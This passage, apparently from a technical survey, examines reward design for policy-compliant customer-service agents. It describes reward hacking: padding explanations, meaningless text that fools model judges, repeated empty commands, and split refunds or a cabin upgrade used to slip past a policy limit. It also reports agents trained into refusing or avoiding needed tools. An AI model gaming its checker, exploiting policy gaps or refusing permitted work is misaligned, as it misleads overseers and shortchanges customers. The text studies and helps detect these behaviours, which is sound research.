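*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) defines this reward using verdicts from the NOMOS gate, but its training uses only whether an attempt succeeded and whether it contained a violation. Here λ is the penalty for one violation. The table shows several formulas applied to the eight attempts, counting one violation in each of the two that skipped consent.

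| Reward | Clean success (4) | Success with a violation (2) | Clean failure (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Zero for any violation | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | +0.65 | +0.42 | −1.72 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.5 | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| Penalty, λ = 2 | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |
| Separate streams, equal weight | +1.15 | −1.15 | −1.15 |

At λ = 0.1, training still encourages the violations. In this group, the violators fall below average only when λ exceeds one third, but that threshold depends on the other attempts. If two attempts succeeded with a violation and the other six failed without one, a penalty of 0.5 would still leave the violators with +1.73. λ must exceed 1 to always rank a clean failure above a success with a violation. A company wants that ranking if a forbidden refund is worse than an unhelpful conversation.

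Another option is to score the weighted share of rules that the agent followed. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, define compliance as

C = 1 − (weight of violated rules) / (weight of all rules)

and give it half the weight in their reward. Correct answers and similarity to a reference sequence of calls each get a quarter. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way gained 38 percentage points in accuracy and 17.5 in compliance on held-out procedures, though the tools only did arithmetic on whole numbers.

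This formula gives an agent partial credit while it is still learning a long procedure. It suits a service desk less well, because each rule added to the checker reduces the penalty for breaking the others. A forbidden refund lowers C by 0.1 when there are ten equally weighted rules, but by only 0.02 when there are fifty.

### Separate streams and single calls

In Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, success and violations form two streams, each normalised on its own before they are added. For whole attempts, this amounts to

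A_i = A_i(u) + w · A_i(−v)

where w is the weight of the violation stream. A rare violation then keeps its influence whatever the size of the raw penalty. If one attempt in eight breaks a rule once, its advantage in the violation stream is −2.65.

Li and Shi explain the benefit through the variance within a group. For a reward R = O + βΦ, with O for the outcome and Φ for the behaviour along the way,

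Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

When all attempts fail or all succeed, Var(O) is zero, and the agent can learn only from differences in Φ. A violation penalty often creates those differences, because only some attempts break the rule. If breaking the rule helps the agent complete the task, the covariance term is negative, and a small penalty cancels only part of the outcome reward.

These formulas still give every step of an attempt the same advantage. The agent that skipped consent may have looked up the reservation correctly and quoted the right price, but a penalty on the whole attempt discourages those steps as well. Clean attempts contain the same steps and push the other way, so the error should average out, though this takes more attempts. Li and Shi avoid it by placing the penalty on the text of the offending call. In simplified form, the advantage of step t is

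A_i,t = A_i(u) − λ · bad_i,t + β · good_i,t

where bad_i,t is 1 if the step breaks a rule, and good_i,t is 1 if it fulfils a duty, such as obtaining consent before a change. This formula favours changing the one forbidden step and keeping the rest. The credit should count only once per duty, or the agent could earn more by asking the same question repeatedly.

Yu's experiments give some support for targeting the call. They used AgentDojo, the hijacking benchmark, and trained the agent on pairs of attempts, each containing a clean success to imitate and a worse attempt to avoid. This method, called preference optimisation, learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts, unlike the group-based methods. When the worse attempt ended at the call the gate had refused, the trained agent committed a violation in 9.2% of its own attempts, compared with 16.9% when the worse attempt ended at a random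 turn. Each figure comes from one training run, and the difference could be due to chance.

Choosing the bad examples by their violations had a clearer effect. The untrained agent violated a rule in 37.2% of attempts. Training only on successes without violations reduced this to 28.8%, barely better than the 30.8% from training on all successes. Adding pairs whose bad example violated a rule reduced it to 10.3%, while adding pairs whose bad example failed without a violation left it at 31.9%. Most successful attempts already had no violations, so discarding the others gave the agent little information about what to avoid.

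### Why doing nothing can win

If the reward were only −v, an agent could get the maximum, zero, by never changing anything. Yu and colleagues found that the NOMOS gate cut state-changing airline calls from 353 to 116 and violations from 0.94 per conversation to 0.01. A reward of −v would rank the gated agent far above the ungated one, and it would rank an agent that refused every request above both.

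A violation count can't tell justified restraint from refusing to work, so task success has to stay in the reward.

Li and Shi tested this directly. When they penalized violations without rewarding the outcome, task success fell to zero in every training run. With both the penalty and the outcome reward, agents on small simulated administration and customer-service tasks kept a high success rate and almost stopped breaking rules. On a benchmark of command-line work, violations fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. Success rates were very low (12.2% without the penalty and 9.7% with it), so the benchmark provides little evidence about whether the penalty harms a capable agent.

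Their design rules also guard against inaction by penalizing specific bad actions, never a lack of progress. An agent penalized for unproductive steps could avoid the penalty by taking no steps at all. They also pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant alternative and show the agent some compliant examples early on. Without the credit and the examples, training did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant.

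Even when the reward includes task success, a high penalty can make doing nothing score better than attempting the task. The ungated NOMOS agent completed 39.2% of its airline conversations, so at λ = 1 its average reward would be 0.39 − 0.94 = −0.55. An agent that made no changes would score at least zero. A lower λ early in training would reduce this incentive, but it would also allow more violations at first.

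Yu's airline experiment shows that counting task success as well as compliance does not always stop an agent from learning to make no changes. Before training, the agent completed 40.0% of the test tasks and made 0.78 changes per conversation. The good examples used in training were successful and compliant, and the bad examples broke a rule. After training, the agent made no changes in 60 conversations but completed 31.7% of the tasks, because some airline tasks correctly end with nothing changed. Yu attributes the lack of changes to the bad examples, which consisted largely of the kinds of change the tasks required.

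An agent can also stop using one tool while its average score improves. On AgentDojo, overall success rose slightly after training, but success on the two held-out travel tasks that required a change fell from 64.3% to zero because the agent had stopped making the calendar entries both tasks needed. Yu argues that training data must show each guarded tool in both permitted and forbidden situations, or the agent may learn to avoid the tool. Limiting each tool's bad examples to twice the number of its legitimate uses raised overall success further but didn't fix the failures on the travel tasks. A developer should therefore track success separately for each tool on tasks that require a change.

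### Blocking forbidden calls or letting them run

During training in a simulation, the checker can either let a forbidden call run and lower the score afterwards, or block the call.

If the call runs, the agent learns that cancelling in this situation leads to a low final score, but it gets no practice in recovering from a refusal. If the company plans to keep a gate once the agent is deployed, the agent will face refusals it never saw in training.

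If the gate blocks the call and returns a reason, the agent can practise a better next step, such as asking for consent and trying again. But a reward based only on completed calls would not penalise blocked attempts. The NOMOS gate let through so few airline violations that such a reward would have had almost nothing to penalise. An agent could then learn to try every cancellation and rely on the gate to block the forbidden ones, and its violations would return if the company removed the gate.

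Counting refused attempts in v fixes this without letting the calls run. It also suits training on real customers, where a forbidden refund costs money. The penalty for a refused attempt should probably be smaller than for a completed violation, since the agent has to explore and the attempt did not harm the customer.

Yu's results fit this concern about unpenalized attempts but don't settle it. One airline agent learned only from a larger model's clean successes. A second learned from the same conversations plus 102 successes that the first agent had achieved with the gate on. Tested without the gate, the second agent completed more tasks (40.0% against 23.3%), but its violation rate was no lower (46.8% of the changes it made were violations, against 40.9% for the first). Both agents had trained on about half of the test tasks, and each figure comes from one training run.

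Ending an attempt when the agent violates a rule is simpler, but it prevents the agent from recovering. Elkoussy and Perez compared two kinds of run-time enforcement on seven untrained models. One blocked a forbidden call with a warning but let the agent insist, and compliance improved for five models. The other ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and for four models it was the worst setting, worse even than no enforcement. In training, ending attempts early would also hide whether the agent could have completed the task within the rules after a refusal.

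### Rewards for single turns on τ-bench

Success at the end of a long conversation is a sparse signal, so researchers have tried rewarding individual turns. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the original airline tasks and tested them on the revised desk. Their first reward compared each turn with the reference answer, giving 1.0 for an exactly matching call, 0.3 for a lookup, 0.1 for a change not in the reference answer and −0.1 for an error.

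This reward made the agents worse. A 30-billion-parameter model fell from 58.0% to 54.0%, while rewarding only final success raised it to 68.0%. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed attempts, so rewarding them did not distinguish good attempts from bad ones. After normalisation, a lookup's own reward contributed only +0.05 on average, and adding the outcome brought its advantage to −0.65, so training discouraged the lookups that the reward was meant to encourage.

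Modecrua and colleagues then adjusted the values repeatedly. They measured how strongly each kind of turn correlated with success, set its reward in proportion, and checked that the final advantage had the intended sign. The reward for a lookup became zero, and a change outside the reference answer received −0.1. With these rewards and less weight on the outcome, the 30-billion-parameter model reached 69.5% and a 4-billion-parameter one rose from 63.8% to 66.7%. These scores are only 1.5 and 2.1 points above training on final success alone. The researchers also attribute 70% of the gap between their first per-turn reward and the success-only reward to a difference in learning rate, so the experiment is weak evidence for the calibrated values.

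Checking the sign of the final advantage is useful for any reward, but the rewards for a policy checker's verdicts shouldn't be based on their correlation with task success. Asking for consent doesn't change the database, so it may not correlate with success and would then earn zero reward. A violation that often helps the agent complete its task could even earn a positive reward.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, take the information from the program that scores the task. They split it into separate conditions, such as whether the customer confirmed a change and whether the right database field changed. Their method then looks for a small set of conditions that would alter the score, and for recorded evidence that a particular action satisfied or violated them. Only those actions receive a correction:

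A_final = A_base + λ · clip(A_VICT, −c, c)

A_base is the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt, and clipping keeps the correction between −c and c. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the correction is zero. At the shop, this happened most often because there was no record of the customer's confirmation, and at the airline because a policy precondition was unresolved.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained with VICT solved 56.6% of shop tasks and 45.1% of airline tasks on τ-bench, compared with 39.1% and 36.0% after ordinary group-based training. Li, Zhang and their colleagues treat these results as supplementary. Their more detailed comparison used a simulated household, where ordinary training scored 77.6%, rewarding every satisfied condition scored 88.6%, and VICT scored 93.7%. When they randomly assigned the corrections to the wrong actions, the score fell to 79.4%. Most of the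 benefit therefore depended on linking each condition to the right action.

The conditions have to reproduce the task's original score, so if that score ignores consent, VICT can't add a consent rule. Someone has to put the policy verdict into the score before VICT can trace the verdict to a call.

### Checker code for each task

Training needs far more tasks than the 50 on the airline desk, and each new task needs a way to measure u. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), a language model writes each task and a validation program for it. The program first confirms that the task can be completed. After an attempt, it tests the final state and returns a reward of 1 or 0. These agents use websites rather than serve customers, but the same method would work with a service desk's database.

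In *CoVe*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to agents that talk with users. They use the same explicit constraints to generate training conversations, verify them, and derive rewards for reinforcement learning. They released 12,000 of the conversations and tested the resulting agents on τ²-bench.

Code that tests only a task's final state can't replace a policy checker. A reward can take u from the task's own code and v from the policy checker, which checks every task against the same clauses. An error in the checker's code for a clause therefore affects every task where that clause applies, while an error in a task's own code affects only that task.

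Even a correct checker provides no training signal if every attempt fails. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used training tasks for the three service desks from Fu and colleagues' AReaL dataset. Ordinary group-based training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 45.6% to 67.5% at the shop and from 31.0% to 46.5% on the airline desk, but the rate stayed at 36.8% in telephone support.

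Their remedy applies when every attempt in a group fails. The model is given the evidence used for scoring, looks for the step where an attempt went wrong, and rewrites that step. A check rejects rewrites that reveal the hidden answer or don't follow from the visible conversation, and a filter removes those too unlike the agent's usual behaviour. The same approach could supply a compliant example when every attempt breaks a rule. But the rewrites rely on the scoring evidence, so if a task's checker wrongly requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, the corrected attempt will include that cancellation and the agent will learn from it.

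## Whether agents learn the checker instead of the policy

Training raises the score the checker gives, but no checker covers the whole policy. A rising score means the agent is following the policy more closely only where the checker matches the policy. Elsewhere, the agent may keep its old habits, lose good ones, or pick up bad ones that the checker rewards.

### Three outcomes and the evidence for each

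Take the shop that requires a supervisor's approval before an agent refunds more than $100 on an order. Its checker tests the size of each refund but keeps no running total. Training could end in three ways:

- **The agent never learns the rule.** Before training, it sometimes paid a second $80 refund on an order without asking for approval, and it does so just as often afterwards.
- **The agent loses the rule.** Before training, it nearly always asked for approval before a second refund. Asking takes extra turns and earns nothing, so the habit fades.
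- **The agent seeks out the gap.** A customer asks for $240 back, and the agent pays three refunds of $80, which it never did before training.

The agent can learn to exploit a gap between the checker and the policy without knowing about the checker, because training reinforces a split refund that happens to score well.

To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher needs a measure that includes the running total, taken before and after training, and a comparison agent trained with the complete rule. The invented figures below show the share of orders on which the agent refunds more than $100 without approval.

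| Outcome | Before training | After training, no running total | After training, complete rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learns the rule | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Loses the rule | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| Seeks out the gap | 5% | 60% | 2% |

Without the comparison agent, an unchanged rate might only mean the rule was too hard to learn, and a rising rate might come from some other effect of training.

The last two rows differ only in the size of the rise, so the researcher also has to look at how the violations happen. Splitting a single request makes sense only to get around the limit on single refunds. She could also lower the checker's limit to $60 and train again. If the refunds then shrink to $60, the agent is responding to the checker.

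The direct test for a service agent would be to train it with one policy checker and score it with another. Modecrua and colleagues measured task success in their training runs, as did *VICT*, but task success can rise while compliance falls. Stoianov and colleagues measured rule-breaking, but they used the same model to supply the verdicts in training and to judge the results. More precise measurements come from simpler tasks, where researchers can calculate the true score of every attempt.

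### An experiment with an exact score

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used authorization policies, which are short programs that allow or block an agent's tool calls. Each policy is an ordered list of rules about ten facts, such as the tool, the user's role and whether a message contains credentials. The first matching rule determines whether the call is allowed. The facts can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can check every case.

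The model in this experiment receives the facts, the policy and a decision that has already been made, and writes a few sentences explaining why the policy allowed or blocked the call. The true score depends on whether the explanation cites the facts that mattered. The program finds these by looking for minimal sufficient reasons, which are sets of facts that fix the decision whatever the other facts are, but would no longer do so if any fact were removed from the set. For example, if a rule blocks any email that sends credentials to a public address, one such set is that the call sends an email, the email contains credentials and the address is public, and the user's role is irrelevant.

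The score combines two quantities. Precision P is the share of the cited facts that matter, and recall R is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites. Leaving aside deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision,

true score = 2PR / (P + R)

One explanation in the study cited eight facts, including all three that mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true score was 0.55.

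The researchers then built seven kinds of faulty verifier and trained the same 4-billion-parameter model against each one for 150 steps. The exact program scored every attempt as well, but the model never received those scores. Before training, the researchers' main measure of a verifier was its selection error. They took pairs of explanations with different true scores and counted how often the verifier preferred the worse one, with a tie counting as half:

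selection error = (pairs ranked wrongly + ½ × pairs tied) / all pairs

A perfect verifier has a selection error of 0, and random choice gives 0.5. The measure also works for a policy checker. Of the eight attempts at the cabin upgrade and extra bag, four were clean, two skipped consent and two failed. If skipping consent and failing count as equally bad, the four clean and four bad attempts form 16 good-bad pairs. A checker without the consent rule ranks eight pairs correctly and ties the other eight. Each tie counts as half an error, so the checker's selection error is 0.25.

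The table shows the model's true score after training, measured on 96 cases from policies it had not trained on. The score before training was 0.731. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two training runs.

| Verifier | What it gets wrong | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | nothing | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | asks only whether the cited facts fix the decision | 0.209 | 0.667, 0.639 |
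| Recall | ignores irrelevant citations | 0.193 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | looks only for the right decision | 0.453 | 0.714 |
| Noisy | misreads whether each fact is cited, 15% of the time | 0.192 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse | confuses related facts | 0.036 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Missing rule | works from a policy with one rule deleted | 0.066 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | uses a model to pick out the cited facts | 0.090 | 0.865 |

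The sufficiency verifier is lenient because it doesn't penalize padding. An explanation that cites every fact always determines the decision, so it gets full marks. In the first run, the verifier's score on the 96 cases reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited facts rose from 6.0 to 7.5 during that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 during the second. When the researchers trained the same model on the exact score, the average fell to about four. This is good evidence that the model learned to exploit the gap, because only the verifier differed and only a lenient verifier would reward the extra citations. Training with the recall verifier, which has the same weakness, produced the same padding.

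The outcome-only verifier rewarded the right decision regardless of the reasons given. Nearly every explanation stated the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 training steps all the attempts scored the same and the model learned nothing. Its true score ended at 0.714, which is hard to distinguish from the starting score. The model could have learned to give better reasons, since training on the exact score raised the true score to an average of 0.871.

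During training, both the sufficiency verifier and the outcome-only verifier gave scores at or near 1. A developer who saw only the reward could not have told that one model was padding its explanations, that the other had stopped learning, or that neither had improved.

### Why a missing rule did no harm

Models trained with a rule missing from the verifier's copy of the policy did as well as those trained on the exact score, even though a missing rule is ordinarily a serious fault. For the main policy that Arunkumar and colleagues examined, deleting the most consequential rule changed 10.1% of all decisions.

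Near the end of training, the two runs with a missing rule had average rewards of 0.619 and 0.458, far below the true scores. But group-based training compares attempts at the same case, and the verifier still ranked those attempts mostly in the right order. If three explanations have true scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and the verifier scores them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, their advantages don't change.

A rule missing from the verifier is more dangerous on a service desk than in this experiment, because a service agent can break that rule, while the experiment's model only explains decisions. In the earlier example, the checker lacked the 24-hour rule and scored forbidden cancellations above correct refusals, so the selection error on that task would be 1.

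Averaging selection error over all tasks could hide a missing rule. If the rule matters in 5% of tasks and its absence causes no error in the rest, the average is about 0.05, lower than the 0.066 that proved harmless in the experiment. A company that measures its checker's selection error should therefore do so separately for each clause, using tasks where breaking the clause helps the agent succeed.

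### What held up in the repeat experiments

In the original experiment, the loss of true score followed a simple formula:

loss ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error, and u is the share of training steps in which the attempts received different scores. The constant β was 1.81 for lenient verifiers, which overrate explanations on average, and 0.77 for strict ones, which underrate them. For the first sufficiency run, with s at 0.209 and u at 0.547, the formula gives a loss of 0.21. The actual loss, compared with training on the exact score, was 0.20. The researchers fitted the formula to these runs, so the close match isn't an independent test.

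Arunkumar and colleagues then rewrote the training program and repeated the work with two models and several other variations. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true score in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven. Padding increased every time. The missing rule again did no measurable harm. Lenient verifiers did more damage than strict ones with the same selection error, although the size of the difference was very uncertain.

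The loss was 0.218 in the original experiment but between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeats, and the researchers could not explain the difference. In one comparison, a weaker model had a loss of 0.017, which could be due to chance, and more preparatory training raised it to 0.087. A model may need a certain level of skill before it can exploit a gap in the checker.

Training on 14 real access-control policies taught the models little, because the untrained model already did well and, in many groups of attempts, every attempt got the same score. A model that had learned from the artificial policies to pad its explanations kept doing so on the real ones. It cited nearly every fact that mattered, along with many that didn't. Its combined score was still the highest of the six models tested, so anyone choosing by that score alone would have picked a model that padded its explanations.

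The models were small, with about 4 billion parameters, and several of the verifiers had only one run in the original experiment. The models wrote short explanations and never talked to a customer or changed a database. The experiment shows that training with a lenient verifier can give a model a bad habit that doesn't show up in the reward, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen to a service agent.

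### Random errors and repeated errors

Some research suggests that faulty verifiers matter much less. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model made several attempts at each problem, and the researchers reversed the results for the whole group of attempts with a set probability. When that probability was 20% or lower, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training without errors. At 30% it was about two points lower, and at 40% it dropped substantially.

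The mathematics explains this tolerance. Reversing every result in a group changes each advantage from A to −A. The average advantage is then

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, this is 0.6A, so the training signal is weaker but still points in the right direction, as it does for any p below 0.5.

The paper's text makes a weaker claim than its title. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a larger loss is possible. Corrupting individual attempts gave somewhat lower scores than corrupting whole groups, but only a few runs tested this. The researchers also drew new random errors each time a problem came up, and they note that this doesn't represent a verifier that always gets the same cases wrong.

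Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that do repeat. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers and gave the verifier a fixed fault. Random errors slowed training without much effect on the final result, in line with Plesner and colleagues' findings. Repeated false accepts could do much more damage, depending on what the verifier accepted:

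- When it accepted answers close to the right one, the models improved for a while and then stopped. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer passed, so there was little left to learn from.
- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with that word and mostly kept their correct reasoning, but they too stopped improving early.
- When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models wrote code-like text with an invented result, and their true score fell almost to zero.

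In the "python" case, the models also lost a skill by seeking out the gap, because they wrote the text that earned the reward instead of doing the calculation.

A verifier's error rate at the start of training didn't predict these results. A verifier with very few false accepts at first could still cause a collapse, because training made the answers it wrongly accepted more common. In another comparison, a verifier that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer caused a collapse. One that accepted errors on both sides had a higher error rate but caused only a plateau.

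A code checker's mistakes are mostly of the repeated kind. A checker that keeps no running total of refunds passes every split refund, so the reward never penalizes splitting. Plesner and colleagues' 20% tolerance for errors therefore doesn't apply to it, even if it is wrong on far fewer than 20% of calls. A language-model judge makes both kinds of error. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with language-model judges, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 without errors. Each result comes from one run, and the two judges differ in more than their error rates.

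Random errors aren't always harmless either. The noisy verifier in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment misread each of ten facts 15% of the time, so it misread at least one fact in about 80% of the explanations. With that verifier, the true score ended lower than it started. Under earlier, less stable training settings, the same noise drove the true score down to 0.083, although even the exact score failed in one run under those settings.

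In the arithmetic experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier repeatedly reject correct answers in a particular format. This did little lasting harm because the models switched to another format and kept learning. A service agent whose correct action is rejected may have no alternative except to refuse the customer, as with the wrongly rejected cabin changes.

### Exploits in the training of tool-using agents

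Agents that use tools have also exploited their rewards during training. Froger and colleagues used an early version of their phone-assistant verifier as a reward. In search tasks, where the only state-changing action is the final message to the user, the agent learned to fill that message with meaningless code-like text. The language model that compared the message with the reference answer accepted it. The researchers added a general check on message style, which stopped this exploit and prevented further ones in their follow-up experiments.

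The agent exploited the part of the verifier that relied on a model's judgement, not the part that compared identifiers exactly.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in software engineering. The reward gives credit for each completed stage of a task, and a language model decides some of the conditions for completion. Agents learned to get that credit by repeating commands that did nothing useful. The researchers therefore added code that penalises known empty actions. This code never gives positive credit, so an agent can't earn anything by satisfying it.

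A 9-billion-parameter model trained without these penalties repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and solved 49.4% of the test tasks. The same model trained with the penalties almost never repeated commands and solved 56.0% of the tasks.

Both agents did better than the untrained model, which solved 44.0%. An agent can therefore learn to exploit a reward while its real performance improves, so a rise in task success does not prove that the reward works as intended. The penalties also cover only the empty actions that Wang and colleagues listed. A service agent could earn credit by asking a confirmation question that the customer has already answered, and a penalty on repeated commands would not apply.

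### An upgrade followed by a flight change

An agent can also find a gap in the policy itself. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an airline customer with a basic-economy reservation, which allows cabin changes but not flight changes. The model first upgraded the cabin, so the reservation was no longer basic economy, and then changed the flights. The benchmark marked this as incorrect.

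On one reading, the model obeyed the policy, because each call met the rule that applied at the time. The customer got the flights she wanted and paid for a better fare, and the policy has no rule that the original fare still counts after an upgrade.

On the other reading, the model evaded the policy. Basic economy is cheap because the customer gives up the right to change flights. If any agent can restore that right when the customer's plans change, the restriction becomes a fee, which the airline may not have intended. A human employee who found this route might reasonably ask a supervisor before using it.

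Clearer wording in the policy removed the behaviour, according to the system card. This fits the first reading somewhat better, because a model that acted only to satisfy the customer might have looked for another way around the rule. But the new wording might have blocked the only workaround available. The case also comes from a test of a finished model, so it doesn't show that training against a checker caused the behaviour.

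Both changes pass if the checker uses the cabin just before each call, but the second fails if it uses the cabin at the start of the conversation. The function `may_cancel` has the same gap. An agent could upgrade the $640 economy reservation to business class, cancel it, and pass the check on both calls.

If the reward for task success depends on whether the customer got what she asked for, training would make this sequence more common. Before training starts, the policy's owner should decide whether the sequence is allowed. Otherwise, how the code happens to score it may determine whether the agent learns to use it.

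### How to detect it

A held-out checker, which never supplies a reward, gives the most direct measurement. It is written from the policy independently of the reward checker, with its own predicates, so that the two don't share errors.

The two checkers will probably disagree before training as well, so the developer should look at how the difference changes. In an invented example, the training checker fails 30% of the agent's changes before training and 4% after, while the held-out checker fails 34% before and 21% after. The agent has improved by both measures, but the difference has grown from 4 to 17 percentage points. The developer can identify the clauses responsible from the changes that only the held-out checker fails.

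Developers also have to avoid using the held-out checker to choose between training runs. If they try 20 versions of the reward and keep the one whose agent scores best on that checker, they are partly selecting for an agent that benefits from the checker's gaps.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers for robots and finds three measures of a verifier's quality: how well it agrees with human labels, how well the robot controller it trains performs, and how it behaves under reward hacking. For a service desk, tests on recorded conversations provide only the first measure. Applying a held-out checker to the trained agent helps with the other two.

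Leaving some rules out of the reward tests whether the agent learns to follow the document or only the rules that earn a reward. The developer writes a check for every clause that code can handle, then leaves a few of the checks out of the reward but keeps their clauses in the agent's instructions. If violations of the unrewarded clauses fall along with the others, the agent has probably become better at following the policy as a whole. If they stay level or rise, it has learned only what the reward covers.

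Withholding the cancellation check would leave that rule partly in the reward, because final-state comparison already penalises most forbidden cancellations. The consent check is a better one to withhold, because the final database is the same whether or not the agent obtained consent. The developer should also withhold checks for clauses that the agent gains by breaking, since training is most likely to weaken compliance with those. Rotating the withheld clauses between training runs would let the developer compare the same clause with and without a reward, but would require more training.

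Altering the policy can show whether the agent reads its instructions or acts from habit. A developer could change the airline's 24-hour window to 48 hours and test the agent with a customer who booked 30 hours ago and has no other ground for cancelling. An agent that follows the document should cancel, while one that has memorised the old limit will refuse. If the window is instead cut to 12 hours, the agent should refuse to cancel for the San Francisco customer, who booked 21 hours ago.

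The checker needs the same changes, and the untrained agent should take the same test. If the untrained agent follows the new limit and the trained one doesn't, training has made the agent less responsive to the text. If both fail, the problem existed before training. The test is useful for a company that changes its policy often, because an agent that had memorised the limits would keep applying them after the next revision.

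People still need to read transcripts, because two checkers can both omit the same policy clause. Reviewers should start with attempts that earned a high reward late in training, compare them with early attempts at the same tasks, and look for new habits that don't help the customer, such as issuing several small refunds on one order, repeatedly asking for a "yes", or upgrading just before a cancellation.

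Once a reviewer has noticed such a habit, code can count it in every conversation, but the count has to match the habit. In Arunkumar and colleagues' original experiment, the number of cited facts distinguished the padded explanations from the others, but the number of words did not, so a monitor that checked only answer length would have missed the padding.
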